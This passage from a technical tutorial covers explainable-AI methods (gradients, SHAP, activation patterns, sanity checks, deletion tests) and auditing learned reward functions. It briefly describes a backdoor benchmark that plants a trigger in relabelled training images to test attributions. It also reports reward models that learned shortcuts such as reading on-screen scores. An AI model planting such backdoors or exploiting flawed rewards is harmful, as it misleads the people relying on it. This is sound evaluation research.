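2. Fit a linear approximation to the model near the input, using LIME or the gradient. Its weights are w.
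3. Weight each training example by its closeness to the input.
4. Compute the linear score w·x for every training example, and regress each feature on this score.

With a penalty λ that stabilises the regression when nearby data are scarce, the result is

a = Cov(x, w·x) / [Var(w·x) + λ],

where the covariance and variance use the weights from step 3. If the input is a centroid, w is the gradient, λ is zero, and the weights are 1 for members of the cluster and 0 for everything else, this is exactly the cluster pattern. Gjølbye and colleagues use the linear score in step 4 instead of the true outcome because regressing on the outcome would explain the task and not the model.

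Their main example is a version of the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, in which neither of two signals predicts the label on its own. The label depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign, and the features are

x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d.

The score (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3) equals s1·s2, so its sign always gives the right label. Its gradient is (s2, s1, s1 − s2). At a point where s1 = 1 and s2 = −1, this is (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor x3 has the steepest slope. Multiplying the gradient by the features' covariance matrix gives (−1, 1, 0), where the entry for x3 is zero. The derivation uses the covariance of the whole dataset, so the zero is exact only for a very wide neighbourhood. As the neighbourhood narrows, the result moves back towards the gradient, as in the table above.

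Gjølbye and colleagues then used XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of artificial images in which a block shape determines the class and the rest is noise. In some versions the noise is smooth, so a model can use pixels outside the shape as suppressors, to estimate and subtract the noise inside it. PatternLocal located the shapes better than the other explanation methods both in an XOR task and when the shapes moved and rotated. But when the shapes moved against smooth noise, two simple edge detectors that don't use the model did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the methods' settings on separate images with known answers, which analysts of real data don't have.

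The second benchmark used brain scans with artificial lesions, and a network had to classify the lesions as compact or irregular. The distances below measure how far an explanation's importance has to move to match the lesions, so lower is better.

| Method | Distance, all values | Distance, values above 0.9 | Share of importance outside lesions, values above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83% |
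| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.171 | 80% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54% |

PatternLocal did worse than the gradient methods when all values counted. It had the lowest distance only after Gjølbye and colleagues kept just the highest values. Even then, integrated gradients placed a smaller share of its importance outside the lesions on average, though its results varied widely. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. PatternLocal also relies on a feature having a similar meaning across examples, but lesions appear in different places in different scans.

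### Which methods highlight suppressors

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how popular explanation methods treat a suppressor. It applies each method to the best possible classifier for a problem with two classes and two features with correlated noise, where only x1 differs between the classes.

| Method | What it measures | Result for the suppressor |
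|---|---|---|
| Gradient and LIME | Slope of the score near the input | Not zero |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change from a baseline | Not zero |
| SHAP | Average effect of adding the feature to others | Not zero |
| Counterfactual | Smallest change that reverses the decision | Includes the suppressor |
| Permutation importance | Accuracy lost when the feature is shuffled | Not zero |
| Partial dependence plot | Average score after setting the feature to a value | Not flat |
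| M-plot | Average score among real inputs with that value | Flat |
| FIRM | Spread of the averages in the M-plot | Zero |
| Activation pattern | Covariance of the feature with the score | Zero |

Wilming and colleagues attribute the success of methods such as the last three to their use of correlations in the data. But using correlations isn't enough, since the version of SHAP that stays on the data manifold also uses them and still highlights the suppressor.

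The electrode example shows why. Suppose s and d are normal with variance 1, and an input has s = 1 and d = 2, so x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and the score is 1. The simpler version of SHAP, which treats the features as independent, assigns 3 to x1 and −2 to x2. The version that accounts for correlations assigns 1.25 and −0.25. The value for x2 is negative because learning x2 after x1 lowers the expected score from 1.5 to 1, even though knowing x2 alone doesn't change it.

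*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, an earlier study by Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), found a similar division in simulated images. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6 in separating informative pixels from the rest, while activation patterns came close to 1. But PatternNet, which applies these patterns throughout a neural network, produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset. Such a map accurately shows where the signal usually appears, but reveals little about why the model gave that image its score.

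### What "important" should mean

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should highlight a suppressor. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, which they call the statistical association property. They reason that people use explanations to compare a model with expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries and choose what to change, and that all these uses assume an association. For example, if a model uses age only to correct blood pressure, a clinician who sees that age affects the score may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

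The opposing argument is that the model uses the suppressor, so an explanation that leaves it out hides a real dependence. Suppose the disturbance has a variance of 9, and the second electrode comes loose and reads zero. The score changes from s to s + d, and its correlation with the signal falls from 1 to 0.32. The gradient (1, −1) shows the dependence on x2 that creates this risk, but the activation pattern (1, 0) doesn't. A developer who removed x2 because its entry in the pattern was zero would cause the same drop in correlation.

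One version of SHAP changes features independently, and the other accounts for correlations between them. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the first for almost all uses because they think the second confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the second for risk management because the first evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice should depend on the application. But neither version reliably gives a suppressor a value of zero, so choosing between them doesn't settle what to do about suppressors.

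Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "changing x2". Haufe and colleagues argue that a model is invariant to a disturbance it cancels completely. This is true if the heartbeat itself gets stronger, because both readings then rise and the score stays the same. But if only the recorded value of x2 rises, the score falls. The gradient measures how the score changes when one input alone changes, while the activation pattern shows how inputs with high scores differ from inputs with low scores.

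Some decisions need both the gradient and the covariance. If a hiring model has a non-zero slope for sex, it may be favouring one sex, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature. The gradient can't distinguish these cases. The covariance between sex and the score shows whether scores differ between the sexes, but not which features cause the difference.

The association criterion has a gap of its own. In the XOR example, x1 and x2 are each independent of the label, and only their combination with other features predicts it. A test of one feature at a time would therefore reject every feature. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that such tests miss interactions. (Their own example, the product of two coin flips coded as 0 and 1, doesn't show this, because each coin is associated with the product.)

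### Changing the feature and changing the outcome

An association with the outcome still doesn't show that changing the feature would change the outcome. Martin and Haufe simulate a diabetes test in which the patient has eaten breakfast. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. With their numbers, the best log-odds of diabetes are

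0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate + constant.

According to the gradient, ten more grams of carbohydrate lower the log-odds by 1.6, which divides the odds of diabetes by about five. But eating ten more grams also raises glucose by 4, which adds 1.6 back. Breakfast is a suppressor, and its activation pattern is correctly zero. Glucose has a positive pattern, but it is only a symptom here, so lowering it before the test would lower the score without affecting the disease.

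Confounding leads to the same mistake. *Feature salience* defines it as an unobserved variable influencing both a feature and the outcome. Suppose smoking stains people's fingers and damages their lungs. Let smoking, u, have variance 1. Staining is u plus independent noise with variance 1, and lung damage is u plus other independent noise. If the records include staining but not smoking, the best linear prediction of lung damage is half the staining.

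| Features in the model | Gradient | Activation pattern | True effect on lung damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staining | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Staining, smoking | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the first row, the gradient and the pattern are both non-zero for staining, even though cleaning someone's fingers would not heal their lungs. The association test doesn't detect this problem because staining is associated with the outcome. In the second row, the gradient happens to match the true effects, while the pattern is misleading. The reverse was true in the breakfast and glucose example, where the pattern was right about the suppressor. Neither explanation is generally a safer guide to causes, and you can't tell from the model which situation applies.

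To avoid collider bias, Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that uses a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. It gives breakfast an importance of zero. In another of their simulations, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and the new version reversed this. But the analyst has to supply the graph, which often requires expert knowledge, and the method takes a lot of computation when there are many features. It still gives glucose a positive importance, because it measures how much information a feature gives about the outcome, not the effect of changing it. To recommend a change in the world, an analyst needs an experiment or causal assumptions strong enough to replace one.

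## Testing an explanation before relying on it

An explanation such as "more income raises the score for these applicants" is a prediction about the model, so anyone who can run the model can check it. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable and reproducible claims. Explanations based on gradients at centroids can meet both standards with little effort. The tests below start with one that takes seconds and end with ones that require retraining the model, rewriting inputs or recruiting people. Because the tests check different claims, an explanation can pass one and fail another.

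### Finite differences

Gradients come from code, and code has bugs. To check the slope of one feature at a centroid c, move that feature up and down by a small step h and compute

[f(c + h) − f(c − h)] / 2h.

This central difference is usually more accurate than a step in one direction only. The saturating score f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) has a slope of exactly 5 at x = 0:

| Step h | One-sided difference | Central difference |
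|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.93 | 5.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.88 | 5.002 |
| 0.001 | 4.988 | 5.00002 |

The step h can also be too small. With 32-bit numbers, a score just above 1 carries a rounding error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing by a tiny step magnifies this error, so at h = 10⁻⁶ the slope can be off by 0.06. It's best to try several step sizes and look for a range in which the slope hardly changes.

With thousands of features, the analyst can instead compare g·u with the central difference along a few random directions u. A mistake in one feature's slope will show up along almost any random direction, unless the mistake is very small.

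The most common mistakes come from how the analyst sets up the computation and reads its output. If the code standardises income before passing it to the model, the analyst may report a slope per standard deviation as a slope per dollar. The code may also differentiate the loss instead of the score, which reverses the signs. If the network uses dropout, which switches off random units during training, an analyst who leaves it on gets a different gradient each time.

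The check also detects methods whose output looks like a gradient but isn't one. Guided backpropagation, a popular way to draw saliency maps, sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through each rectified linear unit. For the score −ReLU(x) at x = 1, it returns 0, but the finite difference is −1.

An explanation that passes has the right slopes at c. Whether they hold anywhere else is a separate matter.

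### Predicting the scores of other members

The gradient g at a centroid c gives a predicted score of f(c) + g·(x − c) for a member x of the cluster. In the running example f = x1·x2, the centroid of A is (1, 2), with a score of 2 and a gradient of (2, 1). For (1.5, 2.5), the predicted score is 3.5 and the actual score is 3.75. For (2, 3), the predicted score is 5 and the actual score is 6. The second point is twice as far from the centroid, and its error is four times as large.

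To summarise the errors, compare them with how much the scores vary:

fit = 1 − Σ[f(x) − f(c) − g·(x − c)]² / Σ[f(x) − f̄]²,

where the sums run over members of the cluster and f̄ is their average score. A fit of 1 is perfect, and a fit of 0 is no better than giving every member the average score. The analyst should use members that played no part in choosing the clusters or the features to report. Otherwise, trying many values of k until the fit looks good would make it misleadingly high.

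If the two features in A vary independently, each with standard deviation s, the fit is 5/(5 + s²). This is 0.95 for s = 0.5, 0.83 for s = 1 and 0.56 for s = 2, so the same gradient can summarize a tight cluster well and a loose one poorly.

The fit is also low when the centroid lies at a peak of the score. In the earlier example of a middle cluster with log-odds of 9 − x1² + 0.1·x2, the gradient at the centroid is zero for x1, even though the score depends on x1. If both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the fit is −0.49. An ordinary linear regression on the members' scores shows whether any linear explanation could do better. Here the best one has a fit of only 0.005, so the analyst should report a range for x1 instead of a direction.

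An explanation can predict scores well and still have the wrong slopes. In the loan example with two identical income figures, three conflicting gradients all predict every applicant's score perfectly. The slope can be wrong even with a single feature. In the earlier cluster where half the members have log-odds of −4 and half have +4, a line with a slope of 0.12 predicts every probability exactly, but the model's slope at each member is only 0.018. The fit measures how well the explanation accounts for differences between members, so a reader who wants to change a member's score needs the editing test described below.

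### Repeating the analysis

A different random start for k-means, a different sample of data or a new training run can all change the explanation. The analyst repeats the analysis with each change, matches each new cluster to the old one it shares the most members with, and computes the cosine between their gradients. The features should be on comparable scales, since the cosine depends on the units.

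Rerunning k-means from new starting points takes the least computation because the model stays the same. If one start merged A and B, the centroid would be (1, 0) and the gradient there would be (0, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.45 with the gradient of either cluster. Resampling the data shows whether a cluster has enough members to locate its centroid. With 100 members and s = 0.5, the centroid of A typically moves by about 0.05 in each feature, and the cosine between its old and new gradients stays above 0.999.

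Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in absolute value. This is 0.22 for 20 features and 0.03 for 1,000, so a cosine of 0.2 is unremarkable with 20 features but well above chance with 1,000. Even gradients with a high cosine can differ in ways that matter to readers. For example, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98 but imply opposite effects of the second feature on the score. The analyst should therefore also count how often each named feature keeps its sign.

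Retraining requires more care because two equally accurate models might give the two income figures the slopes (1, 0) and (0, 1). These gradients have a cosine of 0, although their on-data parts have a cosine of 1. The disagreement matters to a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about applicants in general, but not to an auditor of one deployed model.

A method can easily be stable without explaining anything. An edge detector marks the outlines in a photograph without using the model, so its output is the same for every trained model.

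### Randomising the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing a trained network's learned parameters with random numbers and checking whether the explanation changes, as it should. They tested this in two ways.

- They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting from the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the explanations at each stage with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time.
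- They shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. It could then do no better than guess on new images. They compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests because they changed substantially, and Grad-CAM passed too. Guided backpropagation's maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

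Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In the image classifier Inception, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same drop for integrated gradients once the last layer is random. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input (or its difference from a baseline). A black pixel has a value of zero, so it gets no attribution whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a genuine explanation.

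The choice of task can also affect the result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network's map may highlight the right place. They designed tasks in which the right place depends on what the network has learned. In one task, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph in the trained network and both photographs in the untrained ones. Guided backpropagation therefore passed, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones. Their evidence is example maps compared by eye, a kind of comparison that Adebayo and colleagues distrust.

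Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems, one of which is that the test favors noisy maps. A standard measure of how similar two maps are depends on their covariance, and a map of random numbers has a covariance of zero with any other map. Such a map therefore gets close to the best possible result even though it explains nothing. Gradients of deep networks often resemble noise, which gives them an advantage over smoother methods.

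The other problem is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If these layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can make the grass relevant, so a faithful explanation should change only partly. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, and found that the outline of a fish remained relevant while lakes, grass and skin remained irrelevant. They also covered parts of each image with a blurred copy and measured how well each method predicted the change in output. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than all three in the randomisation test.

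In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the test to address these criticisms. One version randomises the network's layers from the bottom up and averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps. Gradient methods did worse once averaging removed their noise. The largest gap between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

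The other version replaces the comparison between maps with a measure of complexity. It sorts the attribution values into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, ξ, and reports

(ξ after full randomisation − ξ before) / ξ before.

A positive value means that the explanation became more disordered, as it should. None of the ten methods was consistently best across datasets and networks, and none produced explanations that became as disordered as random numbers. But a histogram ignores where the values are, so a heatmap whose values moved from the dog to the sky would score zero.

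For explanations at centroids, the randomisation test is a weak check of the gradient itself. The gradients of two unrelated networks have a cosine near zero, but so do two lists of random numbers. The test works best combined with the stability test, since a trustworthy explanation should pass both. Random numbers fail the stability test because they change each time the analyst repeats the calculation. An edge detector is stable, but it fails the randomisation test because its output doesn't depend on the model.

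The test is more valuable for the step that turns a gradient into words. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights produced features that received apparently meaningful descriptions and scored as interpretable on automated metrics. The paper concludes that high average scores are not evidence that sparse autoencoders capture what training adds, but leaves open whether they do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for other methods, including some that look for causal mechanisms inside a network. An analyst can apply the same control by running the whole procedure, including the naming step, on a randomised copy of the model and mixing the resulting names with those from the real model. If colleagues can't tell which names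 came from the real model, the plausibility of those names is not evidence that they are right.

### Deleting and inserting features

If an explanation ranks features by importance, removing the top ones should change the score most. In a deletion test, the analyst replaces features with a neutral value, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the score after each step. In an insertion test, the analyst starts from a neutral input and restores the features in the same order. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second. Analysts usually summarize each test by the area under its curve.

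These tests suit attributions better than gradients, because deleting a feature is a large change measured against a baseline. At the centroid of A, setting either feature to zero lowers the score from 2 to 0, so the two look equally important. If each feature is instead replaced with its value at the centroid of B, (1, −2), replacing x1 changes nothing and replacing x2 lowers the score by 4. The gradient at the centroid of A, (2, 1), correctly ranks x1 first for small changes but would fail this second test.

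Some recent methods search for the best regions directly. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each photograph into 64 regions and looks for a small set that keeps the model's confidence high when everything else is hidden. It reports the best insertion and deletion results so far for methods that only run the model forwards. But the search maximises almost the same quantity that the insertion test measures, so a high insertion score partly follows from how the regions were chosen. More practically, applying a single mask corrected 94% of the cases in which one vision-language model reported objects that weren't in the picture, and 96% of such cases in another.

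A photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because the input is strange rather than because the model needed the missing pixels. Yang and colleagues trace this objection to Hooker and colleagues, who proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). The analyst deletes the top-ranked features from all the data, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model is trained on images with holes, so the holes are no longer unfamiliar. The pixel-ranking experiment on real photographs described earlier, from the paper that introduced BlockMNIST, used a variant of this test.

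Retraining the model after deleting inputs creates a different problem, because the new model isn't the one the analyst set out to explain. Suppose a loan model uses the income figure x1 and ignores its duplicate x2. An explanation that ranks x1 first is right. But after the analyst deletes x1 and retrains, the new model uses x2 instead, so accuracy doesn't fall and the explanation appears to have failed. The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the correct label. If an explanation marks exactly the pixels of a handwritten 7, deleting them leaves a hole in the shape of a 7, which the new model can learn to recognise.

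Deletion without retraining tests the original model on odd inputs, while ROAR tests how much information about the outcome the remaining features contain. For tabular data, a reasonable compromise is to replace a feature's value with values from other members of the same cluster, which keeps each value realistic, although its combination with the other features may not be.

### Models with a planted answer

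None of the tests so far compares an explanation with one known to be correct. Researchers can make that comparison if they build the model or the data so that they know which features matter, as XAI-TRIS does with its artificial shapes.

The backdoor benchmark by Yang and colleagues does this for photographs.

1. Add a faint pattern, the trigger, to a tenth of the training images, and relabel these images as one chosen class.
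2. Train a classifier. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, between 99% and 100% of test images with the trigger then went to the chosen class. Accuracy on clean images hardly suffered: it was 94.3% for an ordinary network and between 92.8% and 93.7% for those with a backdoor.
3. Explain why an image with the trigger gets the chosen class, and select the highest-ranked pixels.
4. Replace these pixels with the same pixels from the clean version of the image, and check whether the classifier still picks the chosen class. Also measure how much of the trigger the selected pixels cover.

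The replacement pixels come from the original photograph, so the repaired image is much more realistic than one with holes. Yang and colleagues admit that this doesn't entirely solve the problem.

One study compared nine methods on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. Gradient methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM) did best on CIFAR-10. Integrated gradients and related methods did best on traffic signs and were more consistent across the datasets. SmoothGrad was among the best at finding the trigger. More visible triggers weren't easier to find.

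The gradient methods did better when Yang and colleagues discarded the signs, so these results support using gradients to find influential pixels but not to decide which way to change them. The planted answer may also be wrong, because a classifier that always responds to the trigger may be using only part of it. The benchmark would then penalise an explanation that correctly marked only that part.

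In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) remove this doubt by setting the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand instead of training them. Each network treats a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and detects a particular group of atoms, called a motif. The networks made no errors on the test molecules, which included more than five million without the motif for each network. The correct explanation marks the atoms of the motif and no others.

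Each network has two versions that make the same decisions but compute the final output differently. The first outputs the strongest match found at any atom, which has no upper limit. The second outputs at most 1, and reaches 1 as soon as it finds a complete motif. The table gives the average probability that an explanation ranks an atom in the motif above one outside it. Random guessing would give 0.5.

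| Method | Output without a ceiling | Output with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

(The last three methods were designed for graphs.) The gradient went from almost perfect to useless, although the networks' decisions were identical. Saturation caused this, because the gradient is zero for every atom at the ceiling. Even in the first version, the gradient marks only the stronger match when a molecule contains the motif twice.

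Integrated gradients avoids the saturation, but for one motif it still ranked the atoms imperfectly in about 15% of molecules. Along the path from an empty baseline to the molecule, an atom outside the motif can briefly raise the output near the threshold, so the method gives it credit even though the final output doesn't depend on it. Matuszek and colleagues used this to build another network for one of the motifs, with extra layers that pass redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. The new network makes the same decisions, but integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules.

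Matuszek and colleagues strongly advise against using WOMBAT to declare one method better than another. It shows that certain failures can happen, but not how often they happen in trained networks. None of its motifs contains a ring, and its scores ignore signs, as do the backdoor results for gradients.

Benchmarks test an explanation method, but not the particular explanation an analyst wants to use. To come closer to testing that explanation, the analyst can add an artificial column to the data, make the labels depend on it in only one cluster, train a copy of the model, and check whether the centroid gradients identify that column in the right cluster and with the right sign.

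### Editing real inputs

The most direct test of "more income raises the score" is to raise the income in real applications and run the model again. Before doing so, the analyst should write down which members will be changed, what the change will be, and how far the score is predicted to move.

In cluster A, raising x1 by 0.5 should raise the score by 0.5 × 2 = 1. The actual rise for each member is 0.5·x2, so members with x2 between 1.5 and 2.5 gain between 0.75 and 1.25. The prediction has the right direction for all of them and roughly the right size. The same edit lowers the scores in B by about 1. Pooling the two clusters would give an average effect of zero, so the results should be reported separately for each cluster.

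Edits must account for the links between features. If an application includes the ratio of debt to income, a change in income must also change the ratio, and the prediction must include both slopes. These links are also why the test is more informative than the fit across members. In the example with two income figures, increasing both tests how the model would respond to a real raise, while increasing only one tests whether it would react to inconsistent paperwork.

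Text is harder to test because changing one property almost always changes others. Suppose the gradient of a reward model suggests that replies with concrete examples score higher. Adding examples makes a reply longer, and the length may be what raises the score. A good control adds the same number of words without any examples. Paraphrases are another useful control because they show how much the score moves when nothing relevant has changed. It also helps if the person making the edits can't see the scores.

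The number of edits needed depends on how much their effects vary. If the average effect is 0.1 and the effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 edits has a standard error of 0.05, which is just small enough to distinguish the average effect from zero. The analyst should report the average change, the change the gradient predicted, and the share of members that moved in the predicted direction, because a good average can hide a large minority that moved the other way.

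An explanation that passes this test correctly describes how the model responds to edits of this kind and size, but it may not describe causes in the world.

### Whether explanations help people

An accurate explanation can be useless if readers draw the wrong conclusions from it. In the TCAV experiment described earlier, people who relied on saliency maps did little better than guessing. The maps came from real networks and the correct answer was known, so the problem was how little people could learn from them.

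Other user studies give mixed results. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour. LIME helped with tabular data, but most other combinations of method and task brought no clear benefit. People's ratings of the explanations also didn't predict how much they helped. In the same year, a study led by Julius Adebayo found that people looking for defective image classifiers relied mainly on the classifiers' predictions and failed to spot the defects from attributions. Asking colleagues whether an explanation is clear or convincing is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them do their task.

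A small experiment could test explanations at centroids. One group of people receives a description of the cluster and several members with their scores. A second group receives the same material plus the explanation. Both groups then see pairs of new members and predict which one in each pair scores higher. The value of the explanation is the difference in accuracy between the groups, because the second group's accuracy alone could come entirely from the examples. To test whether the explanation helps people find faults, the experimenter can plant a fault in half of the models, such as a dependence on an irrelevant column, and count both the faults people find and their false alarms.

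### A reporting checklist

The five choices that Sarpong and Commey want attribution studies to report, such as the reference point and the path, don't arise for a plain gradient at a centroid, but it involves choices of its own. A report should include:

1. The version of the model and the exact output that the analyst differentiated.
2. The features, their units and any scaling.
3. The clustering method, the number of clusters, the size of each and how much each feature varies within it.
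4. The point used in each cluster, its score and whether a real input could have those values.
5. The signed slopes at that point, beside the average and root-mean-square slopes over the members.
6. The largest disagreement with finite differences, and the step used.
7. The fit on held-out members, with the fit of a linear regression for comparison.
8. The cosines across new starts, samples and training runs, and any named feature that changed sign.
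9. The result of running the same recipe on a randomised model.
10. The edits: how many, their predicted and actual effects, the controls, and the share of members that moved the wrong way.
11. The claim that the explanation is meant to support, and whether it concerns one model, all models trained this way or the world.

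## A worked case: auditing learned reward functions

Developers train a reward function when they can't write down exactly what they want an agent to do. If the agent then behaves badly, they can't tell from its behaviour alone whether the reward is wrong or the agent's training failed, so it helps to inspect the reward directly. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did this with gradients in a setting small enough to check every step. They explained individual inputs instead of clusters, but their audit is otherwise close to the recipe.

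### From gradient to verdict in a gridworld

The environment was an 11 × 11 greyscale image in which an agent had to reach a goal block, placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues used an expert agent's moves to train a network to predict this reward from the images before (s) and after (s′) each move. The network learned from the true rewards instead of people's noisy judgments, so this should have been an easy case.

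1. **Gradient.** They computed the slope of the learned reward with respect to every pixel of both images and mapped the absolute values. The slopes were far larger for s′ than for s.
2. **Comparison with the true rule.** The environment's code finds the goal in s and checks whether the agent covers it in s′. A network that mostly ignores s can't be following this rule.
3. **Conjecture.** They guessed that the network outputs 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in s′, and 1 if not. In the training data, a goal disappears from view only when the agent covers it, so this shortcut always gives the right answer there.
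4. **Hand-made inputs.** They built moves that never occur in the environment and ran the network on them.

| Hand-made input | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | A large negative number |

The first two results fit the conjecture, but the third doesn't, because the conjecture allows only 0 and 1. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the network gives a negative reward for visible goals instead of a positive reward for their absence.

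The gradient showed which image mattered, and the hand-made inputs showed how it affected the reward. Signed gradients might have hinted at the penalty, but they describe the effect of making pixels slightly brighter or darker, while a goal is either present or absent. Taking the gradient at a centroid would have worked poorly, because averaging these images gives two faint goals and a smeared agent.

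Michaud and colleagues then changed the environment so that both corners always had a goal. The learned reward was now about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, instead of 1 and 0. Yet agents trained on it earned almost exactly as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward was still higher for reaching a goal, which was enough to teach the right behaviour.

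They also describe an environment in which this would fail. If touching some object removed every goal, the learned reward would lead the agent to that object, and the agent would earn no true reward. So the verdict is that the network learned the wrong rule. The rule is adequate in both environments they tested but could fail completely where an agent can make goals disappear.

### Atari rewards that read the score

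For Atari games, the reward networks took the four latest frames as input and predicted whether the player had just scored. A single pixel matters little in these games, so Michaud and colleagues used occlusion maps. They blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. They also tried integrated gradients, Shapley values and other methods, which performed poorly.

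In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball at a wall of blocks, the ball usually mattered most, while in Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display did. Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same step as the reward, so the network can predict the reward just by detecting a change in those pixels. Breakout updates its display one step later, too late to help. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Breakout network's outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became much noisier, as the maps suggested.

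They then trained agents on each reward and measured how many points the agents earned.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The Breakout reward had the more sensible map, but its agents fell slightly further short of agents trained on the true reward than the Seaquest agents did. The Seaquest agents came closest to the true-reward agents after the score was removed. The maps correctly predicted which network's outputs would change, but not which reward would train the better agent.

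Michaud and colleagues explain that these methods treat every change in output as equally important. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes every slope but not the best behaviour. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the reward only slightly, yet alter the best behaviour. Potential shaping, which Jenner and Gleave try to remove before interpreting a reward, also changes slopes without changing the best behaviour.

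### A reward that passed its tests and ruined the agent

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards on 52,326 preferences between pairs of simulated robot movements. The rewards predicted new preferences accurately, but they were flawed enough that robots trained on them often failed.

| Task | Accuracy on new preferences | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
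|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the bad behaviour higher than the good, so the robots' training wasn't to blame. In the reaching task, the learned reward averaged 45.0 for the robots that failed and 3.4 for those trained on the true reward.

Gradients helped explain the failure in the reaching task, where the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward had a positive slope for the vertical difference between the arm and the target, which the robot should have reduced, and for one joint's speed. Once the robot started spinning, that speed varied over a wide range and added a lot to the total. To judge how much a slope matters, an auditor should multiply it by the range of the feature that a trained agent can reach, which may be much wider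 than the feature's standard deviation in the training data.

In the feeding task, gradients at the centroids of the training data would miss an error in the learned reward. Almost all the training movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. Let y be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. A correct reward would contain a term like −|y|, but the learned reward behaved more like −y, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head scored better than feeding the patient. At y = 1, both terms have a slope of −1, so a gradient at a centroid in front of the face would look correct. At y = −1, the correct slope is +1, but the learned slope is still −1.

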